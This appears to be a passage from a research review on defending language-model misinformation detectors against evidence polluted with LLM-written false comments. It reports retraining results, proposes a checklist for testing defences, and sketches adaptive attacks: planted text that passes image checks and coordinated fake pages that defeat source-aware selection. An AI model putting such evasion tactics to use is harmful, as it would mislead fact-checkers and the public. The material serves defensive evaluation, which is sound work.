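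The largest gains from retraining were on particular datasets. For example, BERT, a language model from 2018, gained 17.9% in F1 on a set of Twitter rumours with comments that a language model had written as if it were the publisher. DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, gained 36.9% on the same set. The average gains across datasets were much smaller. When the false comments reversed the original commenters' opinions, BERT gained 1.9% on average and DeBERTa 1.3%. Retraining did little for GET, a detector that had lost only a few percent of its accuracy to pollution. It also did little for detectors that had lost half their comments, because it can't restore missing evidence.

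The method needs corrected examples equal to about 6% or 7% of the original training data. Professional fact-checkers would have to produce these while the detector was already making mistakes. It is also hard to know when to stop training, because no labelled examples remain to check whether the detector is still improving. A detector trained on one kind of false comment may do poorly on the next kind.

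### A checklist for judging a defence

The table lists five things to look for in a test of a defence, and which of these studies provide them.

| A good test ... | Studies that do this |
|---|---|
| runs the defended system on clean evidence | *Trust Before Fusion* |
| reports real and fake claims separately | Yan and colleagues |
| uses false evidence from generators that played no part in developing the defence | None clearly |
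| varies the amount of false evidence while the defence is active | None |
| includes an attacker who knows the defence | None |

Qazi and colleagues' test of the GLAD filter also meets the first requirement. The second requirement applies to *The Facade of Truth*, which contains no true claims, but not to QIMG-7, because QIMG-7 tests question answering.

Yan and colleagues come close to meeting the third and fourth requirements. They varied both the generator and the amount of pollution, but describe those tests only for detectors without a defence. *The Facade of Truth* uses analysts that didn't write the false evidence, but GPT-4.1 generated all of it. QIMG-7 has seven kinds of polluted image, but its text is either entirely clean or, it seems, entirely false.

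A defence may work only at certain levels of pollution. Voting should do best when false items are few enough to affect only a minority of the groups. Source-aware selection may do best when the text is so bad that the model can safely ignore all of it. A test at 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% pollution would show where each method stops helping.

An attacker who knew about these defences could prepare for them. Planted text could pass the check against the photograph by repeating the caption's story while describing only what the picture shows. Several planted pages could pass source-aware selection by agreeing on every detail. The revision process in *The Facade of Truth* could be used to test the analyst's warnings. GPT-4.1 would keep rewriting the evidence after the warnings were in place, and the researchers would count how many false claims GPT-5 still rejected.
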